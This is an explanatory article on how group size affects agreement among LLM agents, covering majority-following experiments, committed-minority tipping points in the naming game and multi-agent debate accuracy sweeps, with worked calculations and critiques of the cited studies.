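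Itkin tested these predictions with responses fitted to DeepSeek's decisions about work and consumption in the EconAgent economy. All five predictions held for consumption, where the response was nearly straight, but two of the five failed for work, where it was strongly curved. When each agent saw its own distorted signal, the error in the work response stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, although Itkin had expected it to shrink as agents were added. Itkin identified curvature as the cause only afterwards, but the fitted curve did imply an error of exactly that size. The fitted responses also implied that adding agents would stop reducing the error at around 29 agents for work and 25,000 for consumption.

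Itkin then repeated the test on 13 sets of responses from models by five developers. The predictions for shared and community signals held in 12 of them, but failed for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the tests fed artificial signals to fitted copies of agents, not to full groups of language models. Itkin also saved each set of predictions in the same repository entry as its results, so readers can't verify from the repository that the predictions came first.

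A small error in a prediction from single agents can matter if the group amplifies it. If every step adds a new error of size ε, the total never exceeds 2ε when each step also halves the existing error, but it can exceed 1,100ε after 50 steps when each step enlarges the existing error by 10%. Such predictions are therefore least reliable for groups close to a tipping point, where small differences grow.

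An error that persists at every N does not mean that the group has something its members' responses lack. When Itkin gave each community its own average agent, the error from community signals largely disappeared. Baumann and Starnini's predictions similarly recovered once they accounted for each agent's number of contacts. The naming game needs an even finer description, because a single average agent would combine histories that lead to different choices, whereas Flint and colleagues' equations track those histories separately.

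## Why do some groups stop agreeing once they grow large?

In the naming game, larger groups of LLM agents usually settle on the same word more reliably. *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026) describes a different experiment, in which agents chose between two meaningless letters. With some models, the groups stopped reaching agreement once they had a few dozen members. The ten models tested were GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2023 and 2024, which have since been replaced by newer ones.

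### Choosing from a list of everyone's opinions

Half of the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, a program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents' opinions, each next to a random name such as "X7v". The prompt calls the others "all your friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. The answer becomes the agent's new opinion.

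The agents get no reward and no instruction to agree. They have no memory, and the list doesn't include their own current opinion, so only the others' choices can guide an agent.

Models often prefer one label to another, even when the labels are arbitrary letters. De Marzo and colleagues therefore swapped the two letters at random during each run, so that a preference for "k" would help each side equally often. This worked for "k" and "z" but not for "yes" and "no", because the models' preference for "yes" was too strong. Because of the swapping, the experiment can show whether a group agrees, but not whether groups lean toward one option, which was the main question in the naming game.

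With 50 agents, all 20 groups running on Claude 3 Opus and all 20 running on GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous by the time each agent had chosen ten times on average. None of the groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and Llama 3 70B groups did in only some runs. Interaction must have produced this agreement, since 50 isolated agents, each equally likely to choose either of two letters, would all agree about twice in 10¹⁵ tries.

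### The majority force

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a group by its average opinion:

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

Here N₊ agents hold the first opinion and N₋ hold the second. An even split gives m = 0, unanimity gives 1 or −1, and a split of 55 to 45 gives 0.1. The researchers measured how often an agent picks the first opinion at each value of m, and found that an S-shaped curve fits the results:

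P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and nearly equals its input when the input is near 0. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it is shown. An agent with β = 0 chooses between the two options with equal probability, and an agent with a larger β reliably follows smaller majorities. Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

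De Marzo told ScienceAlert, in *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, that every model followed this law. The preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no measurable majority force and went slightly against small majorities.

Whether a small lead grows depends on whether β is above or below 1. Suppose that 55 of 100 agents hold the first opinion. With β = 2, an agent picks that opinion 60% of the time, which is more than its current share, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.8, an agent picks it only 54% of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. If every agent chooses again, the expected new value of m is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). Repeating the calculation gives:

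| Round | m with β = 2 | Share holding the first opinion | m with β = 0.8 | Share holding the first opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 55% | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.08 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 69% | 0.06 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 82% | 0.05 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 93% | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Long run | 0.96 | 98% | 0 | 50% |

Near an even split, tanh(βm) is almost the same as βm, so each round multiplies the lead by about β, which is why the dividing line is at β = 1. In the experiment the agents choose one at a time, which makes the change more gradual but doesn't move the dividing line.

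### Why unanimity is harder than a majority

A large group with β above 1 keeps a lasting majority but doesn't necessarily become unanimous. With β = 2, the majority levels off at 98% because each agent still picks the less popular opinion about 2% of the time. A group of 50 has one dissenter on average, and has none about a third of the time. A group of 1,000 has about 21 on average, and the chance of it having none at any given moment is far below one in a million.

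Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force to become unanimous. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number equals one when

β = ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the group's random fluctuations. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Above it, the time to reach unanimity grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. Below it, unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

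Even if β, the majority force, never changed, a large enough group would stop reaching unanimity, because a rare event is more likely to happen at least once among many agents. But De Marzo and colleagues found that β also weakened as the group grew, in nearly every model they tested at several sizes. In weaker models, β was close to 1 with only a few tens of agents, while in some of the strongest it stayed well above 1 even with 1,000.

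The critical consensus size is the group size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. ScienceAlert reports the published figures as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups could still agree at 1,000, the largest size in the experiment. An earlier version of the preprint, which used β = 1 as the threshold, gave upper bounds of about 50 for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. If both sets of figures are right, a group of 100 GPT-4o agents would keep a majority for one letter without becoming unanimous.

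The time groups took to agree followed a similar pattern. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, it grew slowly at first and then rose sharply as group size approached its limit. GPT-4 Turbo groups of up to 1,000 agents took about as long to agree as the magnet model predicts for β = 3.75, although De Marzo and colleagues ran only one group of 1,000.

Just above its limit, a group has one large majority and a few dissenters who keep changing. If β falls below 1, the group is split about evenly, but agents constantly switch sides. An agent has no memory and cannot see its own opinion, so it has no earlier decision to stick to. The University of Konstanz's announcement on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, is therefore misleading for this experiment when it describes a group above its limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision.

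### Do more capable models agree in larger groups?

At N = 50, β had a correlation of 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding. De Marzo and colleagues report that critical size grows exponentially with such scores. They compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 to 300 others. The comparison is loose because Dunbar's number concerns personal relationships, while these agents only read lists of letters.

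The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only ten models, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.94. De Marzo and colleagues contrast it with a weaker correlation of 0.49 between β and the length of text a model can accept, but ten models are too few to establish that one relationship is stronger than the other.

Prompt wording also matters. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions, some of which described "people" instead of "friends" or asked which group on a social network the agent wanted to join. GPT-4 Turbo's curve hardly changed. For Llama 3 70B, two of the five versions gave a very different curve that the formula did not fit, so the model's limit of 30 agents applies to one way of asking the question.

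### Can the agents read the list?

Each agent reads a list of the other agents' opinions, which has 29 entries in a group of 30 and 999 in a group of 1,000. The list is all an agent knows about the others, so β can fall as the group grows only if agents respond differently to longer lists. They might be worse at finding the majority in a long list, or they might find it equally well but be less inclined to follow it.

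A longer list does not necessarily weaken the majority force. A majority of 55 to 45 has the same proportions as one of 550 to 450, so an agent that judged only proportions would respond equally to both. An agent that picked five names at random and adopted the majority opinion among them would also have a constant β, about 1.9 for narrow leads, whether the list had 50 names or 5,000.

Itkin (2026) argues that the critical size reflects a limit of perception. Itkin gave six models the original prompt with lists of different lengths and fitted β to their answers. The models could always identify a majority of 75 to 25. With narrower majorities, three did worse as the lists grew.

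Itkin then added a sentence to the prompt that stated how many agents held each opinion. GPT-4o's β stopped falling and stayed so high at every length that its groups would have no critical size. The addition made no difference to DeepSeek-chat, whose β had been level at about 1.9 without it. Here are the estimates from both studies:

| Model | Published limit of De Marzo and colleagues | β as the list grows, from Itkin | Limit from Itkin |
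|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | falls | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | falls | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-chat | – | level at about 1.9 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | – | too high to measure | none |

The two newest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, identified even narrow majorities perfectly. Both are reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, so they might have counted the opinions one by one.

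These estimates warrant caution. They come from one researcher, who questioned single agents about prepared lists and simulated groups from their answers instead of running groups of real models. Itkin acknowledges that this method overestimates β for small groups. The limit for GPT-4o is more than ten times the originally published figure, which Itkin's table wrongly describes as unreported. The extra sentence also lengthened the prompt and drew attention to the numbers, and Itkin did not test those effects separately.

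Itkin also uses β = 1 as the threshold, which is the condition for a lasting majority. The threshold for unanimity is ½ ln N, which exceeds a constant β of 1.9 once the group has more than about 45 agents. A thousand DeepSeek agents would therefore keep a majority of about 97%, but they would almost never all agree. At that constant β, DeepSeek would have a critical size for unanimity but not for a lasting majority.

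The perfect response to a 75–25 majority is also inconsistent with β having fallen to 1, because under the formula an agent would then follow such a majority only 73% of the time. A single β can't describe an agent that ignores narrow majorities but always follows wide ones. A large group of such agents might never leave an even split, but could easily keep an agreement it already had.

### Reading the majority and following it

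De Marzo and colleagues had already considered whether poor counting explained their results and concluded that it did not, although Itkin credits them with the opposite view. They gave the models sequences of the letters "k" and "z" and asked which letter was more frequent. In the harder version, neither letter made up more than about 60% of the sequence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly identified the majority letter in 84% of 51-letter sequences and 80% of 501-letter sequences. It did better than GPT-4 Turbo at both lengths, even though GPT-4 Turbo strongly follows the majority opinion and GPT-3.5 Turbo does not follow it at all. A model that can identify the majority therefore does not necessarily adopt the majority's opinion.

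GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.5% for 51 letters to 76% for 501. Those rates correspond to a β of about 9.6 for the shorter sequences and 6.5 for the longer ones, while a group of 501 needs a β of only about 3.1 to become unanimous. If GPT-4o agents simply adopted whichever letter they judged more frequent, groups of 500 should be able to agree, yet their published limit is about 80. The sequences were probably easier to read than the lists, which had a random name on every line, but poor counting seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

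In one check, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, without asking it to choose one, and β stayed level as the list grew. Itkin presents this as support for a perception limit, because it shows that long prompts don't always weaken the response. But it also suggests that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when that is all it is asked to do.

GPT-4o may be able to compare the two sides but not do so carefully when asked which opinion to support, which would explain the results. The original prompt asked for only the opinion, which left no room to work out a count. Including a tally in the prompt removes the need to count. DeepSeek's β stayed at 1.9 even with the tally, so DeepSeek must sometimes have chosen the minority opinion when the prompt gave the counts. The majority force therefore depends on both how well a model identifies the majority and how strongly it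 tends to follow it, and the tally helps only with identification.

Later research on counting supports part of Itkin's explanation. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested how well models count up to 20 items scattered through a passage. Without a reasoning step, accuracy dropped sharply as the count rose, even in short passages. Reasoning helped, but accuracy still fell when the count was large and the passage was long. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that seven chat models often miscounted short, fully visible lists, and did so in different ways. Both studies required exact counts, but a model can find a majority without one. Miscounting 60 as 58 doesn't matter if the other side has 40.

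However, the majority force can hold steady without reasoning. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a follow-up by De Marzo and other researchers, used nearly the same full-list prompt with newer models and turned reasoning off or down to a minimum. In the three models tested at different sizes, β stayed about level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The decline therefore seems to be specific to particular models and prompts rather than a general law about large groups.

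The follow-up also kept the preferences that the first experiment had removed by swapping labels. It used 100 pairs of real opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive bias h favours the first opinion. If the majority force β is large and h is small, a group can keep a majority for either opinion, including the one its members are biased against. With β = 2, this is possible for biases up to about 0.27. Groups of fifty Gemma 3 27B agents settled on "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between it and "biological sex classification", but almost every group stayed with the second opinion when about 90% of its agents started with it. A strong majority force makes agreement easier to reach, but it also makes a group more likely to keep whichever opinion had an early lead.

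### A sharp limit that one agent can reveal

In the majority-following experiment, adding agents changes β by making every agent's prompt longer. The same formula describes a magnet, with β corresponding to the inverse of temperature. A group that agrees at 60 members but not at 120 seems to have gone through a collective change, like a magnet that loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. The analogy is imperfect because adding atoms to a magnet does not change its temperature.

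Itkin therefore argues that the critical size is not a true collective threshold. With β fixed, the condition for a lasting majority is the same at every size. Group size can limit such majorities only if each agent's response weakens as the group grows. An experimenter can detect this without running a group, by showing one agent invented lists of 20, 200 and 1,000 opinions with the same 55–45 split. If its answers change with the length of the list, the effect of size is already present in a single agent.

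Here, an agent's response changes with group size N because the prompt does, whereas in the naming game group size changes only how often each memory occurs.

Agreement in these groups still comes from interaction, since isolated agents with neutral labels would not agree. It does not meet Flint Ashery and colleagues' strict definition of emergence, which requires local interactions, because every agent sees the whole group. The limit can come from how each agent uses its prompt, but feedback between agents makes it sharp. An agent whose β falls from 1.1 to 0.9 behaves only slightly differently, but repeated choices turn that small change into the difference between a lasting majority and an even split.

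An experimenter could separate the effects of list length and group size by varying them independently, for example by always showing each agent 20 randomly chosen opinions. If the limit on the size of groups that can agree disappeared, the long list would have been the cause. Very large groups would probably still be unanimous less often, because more agents mean more chances for one to dissent.

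The same problem affects games in which agents exchange arguments. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number. In every round, it proposed a number with a short justification, read the other agents' proposals and justifications, and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if it stopped within 50 rounds with every agent on the same number, and at least one agent had started with that number.

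Without any disruptive agents, the success rate was 46.6% for groups of 4 and 33.3% for groups of 16. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time. If agents had failed independently, each with the same probability at both sizes, a success rate of 46.6% with four agents would imply only about 5% with sixteen, so the larger groups succeeded much more often than independent failures would predict. Each added agent brought another proposal and justification to read, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this extra text from the effect of needing more agents to agree.

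Other changes mattered more than group size. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and groups running on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Leaving out a warning that some agents might be malicious raised the larger model's rate from 59.1% to 75.4%, although no malicious agents were present in either case. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo says that goals or rewards should make coordination "easier rather than harder". The agents in the study by Berdoz and colleagues knew that their goal was to agree, and the results show that an explicit goal isn't enough to make agreement reliable. They don't refute De Marzo's prediction, because choosing among 51 numbers is harder than choosing between two letters and the study had no version without the goal.

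### Why size has the opposite effect in the naming game

A naming-game agent reads at most five past rounds at any group size, much like the agent that looks at five random names from a list. It can learn only a little about the whole group's behaviour from five encounters, but it learns no less in a larger group as long as partners are drawn at random.

Chance matters less in larger groups, so larger naming-game groups favour the same word more consistently. In majority-following groups, two other effects of size work against agreement. Each agent sees a longer list of opinions, which weakens the majority force in some models, and unanimity requires more agents to make the same choice at once. When neither effect is strong, seeing everyone's opinion helps a group agree, because all the agents can respond to the same small lead. This is why GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed quickly, even with hundreds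 of members.

The experiments also measure different outcomes. Flint and colleagues looked mainly at which word won among the groups that agreed, whereas De Marzo and colleagues looked at whether groups agreed at all, after removing any advantage for one letter. As it grows, a group could therefore become less likely to agree, even as the word it would agree on becomes more predictable.

Local information does not guarantee agreement in large groups either, as the Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "old" and "young" showed.

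## Does the minority needed to overturn a convention depend on group size?

A group that has settled on one word can still abandon it. Researchers test how firmly a convention holds by introducing a committed minority, a set of agents that always use another word. According to critical mass theory, the whole group switches to that word once the minority's share of the group reaches a threshold, called the critical mass. Below the threshold, the group stays in a mixed state, in which the committed agents use their word and most of the others keep the old one. If the critical mass were the same share at every group size, researchers could use an experiment with 24 agents to work out how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention among thousands.

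### About 10% in the naming game

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) calculated the critical mass for the minimal naming game with two words. Committed agents always say A, and all the others start with only B on their lists. An agent that hears A becomes undecided between the two words, but when the minority is small, the undecided agent will probably hear B next and return to B alone.

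For a very large group, let p be the committed share, and let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the shares of uncommitted agents that have A, B or both on their lists. These shares change according to

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_A + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B

The terms without p describe uncommitted agents influencing one another, and they treat the two words alike. Committed agents add the last term in each equation. They make B users undecided at a rate of p n_B, and turn undecided agents into A users at a rate of (3/2) p n_AB. (The factor is 3/2 because an undecided agent settles on A whenever a committed agent speaks to it, and also when it says A to a committed agent, which it does half of the time.)

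The equations have a stable mixed state as long as p, the minority's share of the group, is below about 9.8%. Just below that value, 65% of the group still have only B on their lists. Just above it, the mixed state no longer exists and the whole group ends up on A.

In a finite group, even one agent committed to A would eventually convert everyone, because complete agreement on A is the only state the group can never leave. The threshold separates fast switches from slow ones. Above it, Xie and colleagues found that the time to switch grows with the logarithm of N, so a group of 10,000 needs about twice as long as a group of 100. Below it, the time grows exponentially with N. If going from 50 agents to 100 multiplied the wait by 10, going from 100 to 200 would multiply it by 100, and going from 200 to 400 by 10,000.

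In any size sweep that stops after a fixed number of rounds, a minority below the threshold may have time to overturn the convention by chance in a small group but not in a large one. The measured critical mass would then rise with N, even though every agent follows the same rule at every size.

The 10% figure also depends on the rules. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports that it falls to about 7% if only the listener updates its list. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds from 10% to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are. Whether a threshold exists at all depends less on the rules. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) added two adjustable parameters to the game and still found a threshold. The time to reach consensus grew logarithmically with group size above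 the threshold and exponentially below it.

### About 25% among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the theory with 194 people, recruited online and split into ten groups of 20 to 30. As in Centola and Baronchelli's 2015 experiment, players met in random pairs to name a face, but this time they gained 10 cents for each match and lost 10 cents for each mismatch. Once all but one or two players were using the same name, the researchers' confederates began typing a different one and continued until the end.

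The researchers ran the groups in five pairs, each with one group that had fewer than 25% confederates and one that had between 25% and 31%. In the groups with fewer confederates, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name in the final round. In the groups with more, at least 72% adopted it. In one pair, the group that succeeded had only one more confederate than the group that failed. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so if all the groups had the same threshold, it lay between those values. Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect 25% to be a universal value.

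They had predicted a threshold of about this size from a model in which each agent remembers the last 12 names it heard and says the most common one. This rule correctly predicts about 80% of the players' choices. Simulations in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) give a threshold of 24.2% for every group size from 1,000 to 100,000, so the minority would need 242 members in the smallest group and 24,200 in the largest. Longer memories raise the threshold, to about 40% for agents that remember 100 names.

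A quarter of a group can defeat a rule that tells agents to follow the majority. The table shows how this happens in a very large group by giving the share of uncommitted agents that use the new name. The simplifying assumptions are that agents all refill their memories together and break ties at random.

| Times agents have refilled their memories | With 20% committed | With 25% committed |
|---|---|---|
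| 1 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 46% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 99% |

With 25% of agents committed, a few of the others happen to hear the new name at least six times out of 12, and 3.4% of uncommitted agents start using it. The new name then makes up nearly 28% of what agents hear, so more of them switch. With 20% committed, this feedback is too weak to overturn the convention, and the new name soon stops spreading. In this simplified calculation, the threshold is also about 24.2%.

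The first row shows what would happen if every uncommitted agent's other partners kept saying the old name. The committed agents win over only 3.4% of the others directly, and almost all of the remaining switches happen because uncommitted agents influence one another.

### From 2% to 67% among LLM agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test in their 2025 study, with the words Q and M. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one word and then had some agents, called committed agents, always say the other word. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each word. As before, M is the strong convention.

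| Model | Group size | Rounds in memory | To overturn Q (weak) | To overturn M (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 3 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 5 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The strong convention was harder to overturn with three of the four models. The exception was Claude, whose groups also had the mildest preference, settling on M in 26 of 40 runs that started with empty memories. Llama 2 groups kept M until two-thirds of their members, a majority, were committed to Q. The figure for Llama 3.1 is zero because agreement on Q was unstable, and groups switched to M without any committed agents, as mentioned earlier.

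The probabilities for short histories help explain why M is harder to displace. After failing once with each word, a Llama 3.1 agent that has just tried Q usually goes back to M, while one that has just tried M goes back to Q less than half the time. Committed agents promoting Q therefore lose more of the agents they have just won over than those promoting M do.

Agents with fuller memories behave similarly. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that as a group approaches agreement on M, its members soon have records that make them very unlikely to say anything else. Agents that agree on the weak convention are more likely to try the other word on their own, which helps a minority promoting that word.

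### What one agent can change in a small group

Each agent makes up 4.2% of a group of 24, so an experiment can measure critical mass only in steps of that size. The 21% for Claude means five committed agents were enough and four, or 17%, were not. The true threshold could lie anywhere between 17% and 21%, and the thresholds for Q and M could differ by up to four percentage points even though both appear as 21%.

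The 2% for Llama 3 is one agent in a group of 48, the smallest minority possible, so the threshold might be lower still in a larger group. In a group of 24, one agent would have been 4.2%.

Llama 3 was tested with a different group size and a shorter memory than the other models, so comparing it with them can't separate the effects of model, group size and memory. In the model that Centola and colleagues used for people, shorter memories lower the threshold, so Llama 3's low figures may be partly due to its three-round memory. Its results also come from three runs per condition instead of ten, and the researchers set its time limit differently. Comparing its two conventions is safer, since both tests used groups of 48 with the same memory. The three models that ran under the same conditions have thresholds from zero to 67%, so the wide range doesn't depend on Llama 3.

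A minority must be a whole number of agents, so a constant threshold can also appear to change with N. Centola and colleagues point out that a minority in a group of 20 can be 20% or 25%, but nothing in between. The table shows the smallest minority that reaches 24.2% in groups of different sizes.

| N | Committed agents needed | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25.0% |
| 21 | 6 | 28.6% |
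| 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
| 25 | 7 | 28.0% |
| 100 | 25 | 25.0% |
| 1,000 | 242 | 24.2% |

In groups of 20, 21 and 24, the measured critical mass would rise by more than three percentage points and then fall again, even though the underlying threshold stayed the same. Results from groups of 24, 48 and 96 would be easier to compare, because every share possible with 24 agents is also possible with 48 or 96.

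Group size can also affect whether the rule for recognising a switch works. Flint Ashery and colleagues required matches in 95% of the latest 3N pairings. One committed agent in a group of 48 takes part in 4.2% of pairings, so about 96% would still match if everyone else kept the old word, and the match rate alone cannot identify a switch. In a group of 24, the agent takes part in 8.3% of pairings, and the match rate would fall below 95%. The researchers also tracked how often agents said the new word, which avoids the problem.

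In September 2026, Flint and colleagues reported that the critical mass among LLM agents varies with group size in small groups. It can rise or fall as agents are added, depending on the model and the two words. In large groups it settles at a constant share, which matches their equations for an infinitely large group.

A threshold measured in a group of 24 therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold in a group of 1,000, and the error could be in either direction. Once groups are large enough that the required share stops changing with size, the number of committed agents needed grows in proportion to N. A sweep that kept this number fixed would make larger groups look more stable, because five agents are 21% of a group of 24 but only 0.5% of a group of 1,000.

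### Influence without a tipping point

Agents can influence one another without producing a threshold. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran groups of 20 agents whose opinions were numbers stored outside the language model. A model put each agent's number into words and converted what the agent heard back into a number. A fixed formula then moved the agent's opinion partway toward what it had heard, while also pulling it back toward its original opinion.

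The researchers raised the committed share from 5% to 40%, using four models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The majority's average opinion moved smoothly with every model. The researchers also proved that their formula cannot produce a tipping point. For example, with the experiment's settings, committed shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% would move the uncommitted agents from 0 to about 0.04, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.25, if the committed agents stay at 1 and the language models pass on opinions without distortion. Each doubling of the minority slightly less than doubles its effect. Because the formula fixes how agents respond, the result doesn't show what they would do if the language model revised their opinions itself. But it does show that mutual influence can produce a threshold only if agents respond more than proportionally to what they hear, as they do when they follow a majority.

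Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that stubborn agents prevented agreement instead of winning the group over. Dhayalkar measured how eight small open-weight models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's, and used the results to simulate groups of 10,000. The stubborn agents always gave a true answer with 95% confidence. Raising their share from zero to 10% changed the group's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the proportion of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100% to zero.

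This is weak evidence against tipping, because the groups did not start in agreement and a 10% minority would also have been too small in most of the naming-game experiments. The measure of agreement may also exaggerate the disruption. Dhayalkar counted a group as agreeing if the standard deviation of its members' confidence was below 0.12. If that calculation includes the stubborn agents, a 10% minority at 0.95 raises the standard deviation above 0.12 whenever everyone else agrees on a value below 0.55.

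### Testing stability, not origin

Isolated agents cannot tip to a new convention, because they never read what the committed agents say. A switch therefore shows that agents respond to others' words, which is why Flint Ashery and colleagues cite tipping against Barrie and Törnberg's data-leakage argument. A switch alone doesn't show that the uncommitted agents influenced one another, since each might have responded separately to the committed ones.

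A sudden switch at a particular share is better evidence of mutual influence, but a single agent can also change abruptly. An agent that always copies the majority in a long record would switch at about 50%, even if all its partners followed a script. An experimenter could check for this by pairing one agent with scripted partners, a fixed share of which always say the new word while the rest always say the old one. If this agent rarely says the new word at the share where a real group switches, the group's switch depends on uncommitted agents influencing one another. In the model of human players, when 25% of partners always say the new word, a lone player says it only 3.4% of the time, whereas a group adopts it completely.

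An experiment that finds a clear tipping point has tested whether a convention is stable, not how it arose. Flint Ashery and colleagues count tipping among the results of self-organisation. The new word does spread through the uncommitted agents without central direction, but the experimenter chose the word, decided how many agents would promote it, and stopped those agents from responding to anyone else.

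The old convention in these LLM experiments did not emerge either, because the researchers wrote it into every agent's memory before the test. In the human study, players reached their first agreement by playing the game, although confederates sped this up in two of the five pairs of groups. A group could also have a tipping point if its members all preferred one word because of their training. And no minority might be able to overturn a convention that arose entirely through interaction.

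## What changes when more agents join a debate?

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), and most later studies use some version of it. The questions usually have a right answer, so researchers can measure whether a larger group is more accurate. They can't do this when agents choose between Q and M, because neither choice is correct.

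### One debate, step by step

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) sets out the procedure formally. In the first round, each agent sees only the question and writes an answer with its reasoning. In each later round, all the agents revise their answers at once, each seeing the question, its own previous answer and the other agents' previous answers. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, a program usually takes the most common answer as the group's.

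*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes an agent's opening answer to a question about handshakes. Three teams of four players meet, and each player shakes hands three times with every opponent and once with every teammate. The agent multiplied each player's 24 handshakes with opponents by 12 players to get 288, then added 18 handshakes between teammates and answered 306. This counts every handshake between opponents twice, so the 288 should be 144 and the total 162. If a second agent had halved the 288, the first agent would see that reasoning in its next prompt and might notice its mistake. But the second agent would also see the wrong answer and might adopt it.

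Adding an agent therefore gives the group one more independent opening answer to pool and gives every other agent one more answer to read. When every agent reads all the others' answers, N agents read a total of N(N − 1) answers per round, which is 12 for four agents and 90 for ten. As explained earlier for majorities of isolated agents, pooling would improve accuracy on many questions even if no agent read another's answer. Only the effect of reading comes from interaction, but a debate's final accuracy combines both effects.

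### What the recent sweeps found

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between two to six agents on 500 questions each from MATH (competition mathematics) and MathVista (mathematics questions about images). Zhang and colleagues used three to ten agents on puzzles about the order of objects, with a single round of revision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

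| Task and model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 | – | – |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 | – | – |
| Order puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 61.2 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| Order puzzles, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – | 72.0 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Scores in the first two rows rise unevenly. From two agents to six, the MATH score rises by 3.2 points, or 16 questions out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. On MathVista, five agents did slightly worse than two, and the whole gain came from adding the sixth. The puzzle results are steadier, with one model gaining about nine points and the other about four.

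Two other sweeps also found small improvements. *Voting or Consensus* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of agents from one to ten on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. A line fitted to the results sloped slightly upward. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents whether an article of the Japanese Civil Code supports a statement. It tested every combination of two to five agents and one to five rounds with Qwen3-8B, and accuracy rose modestly with the number of agents.

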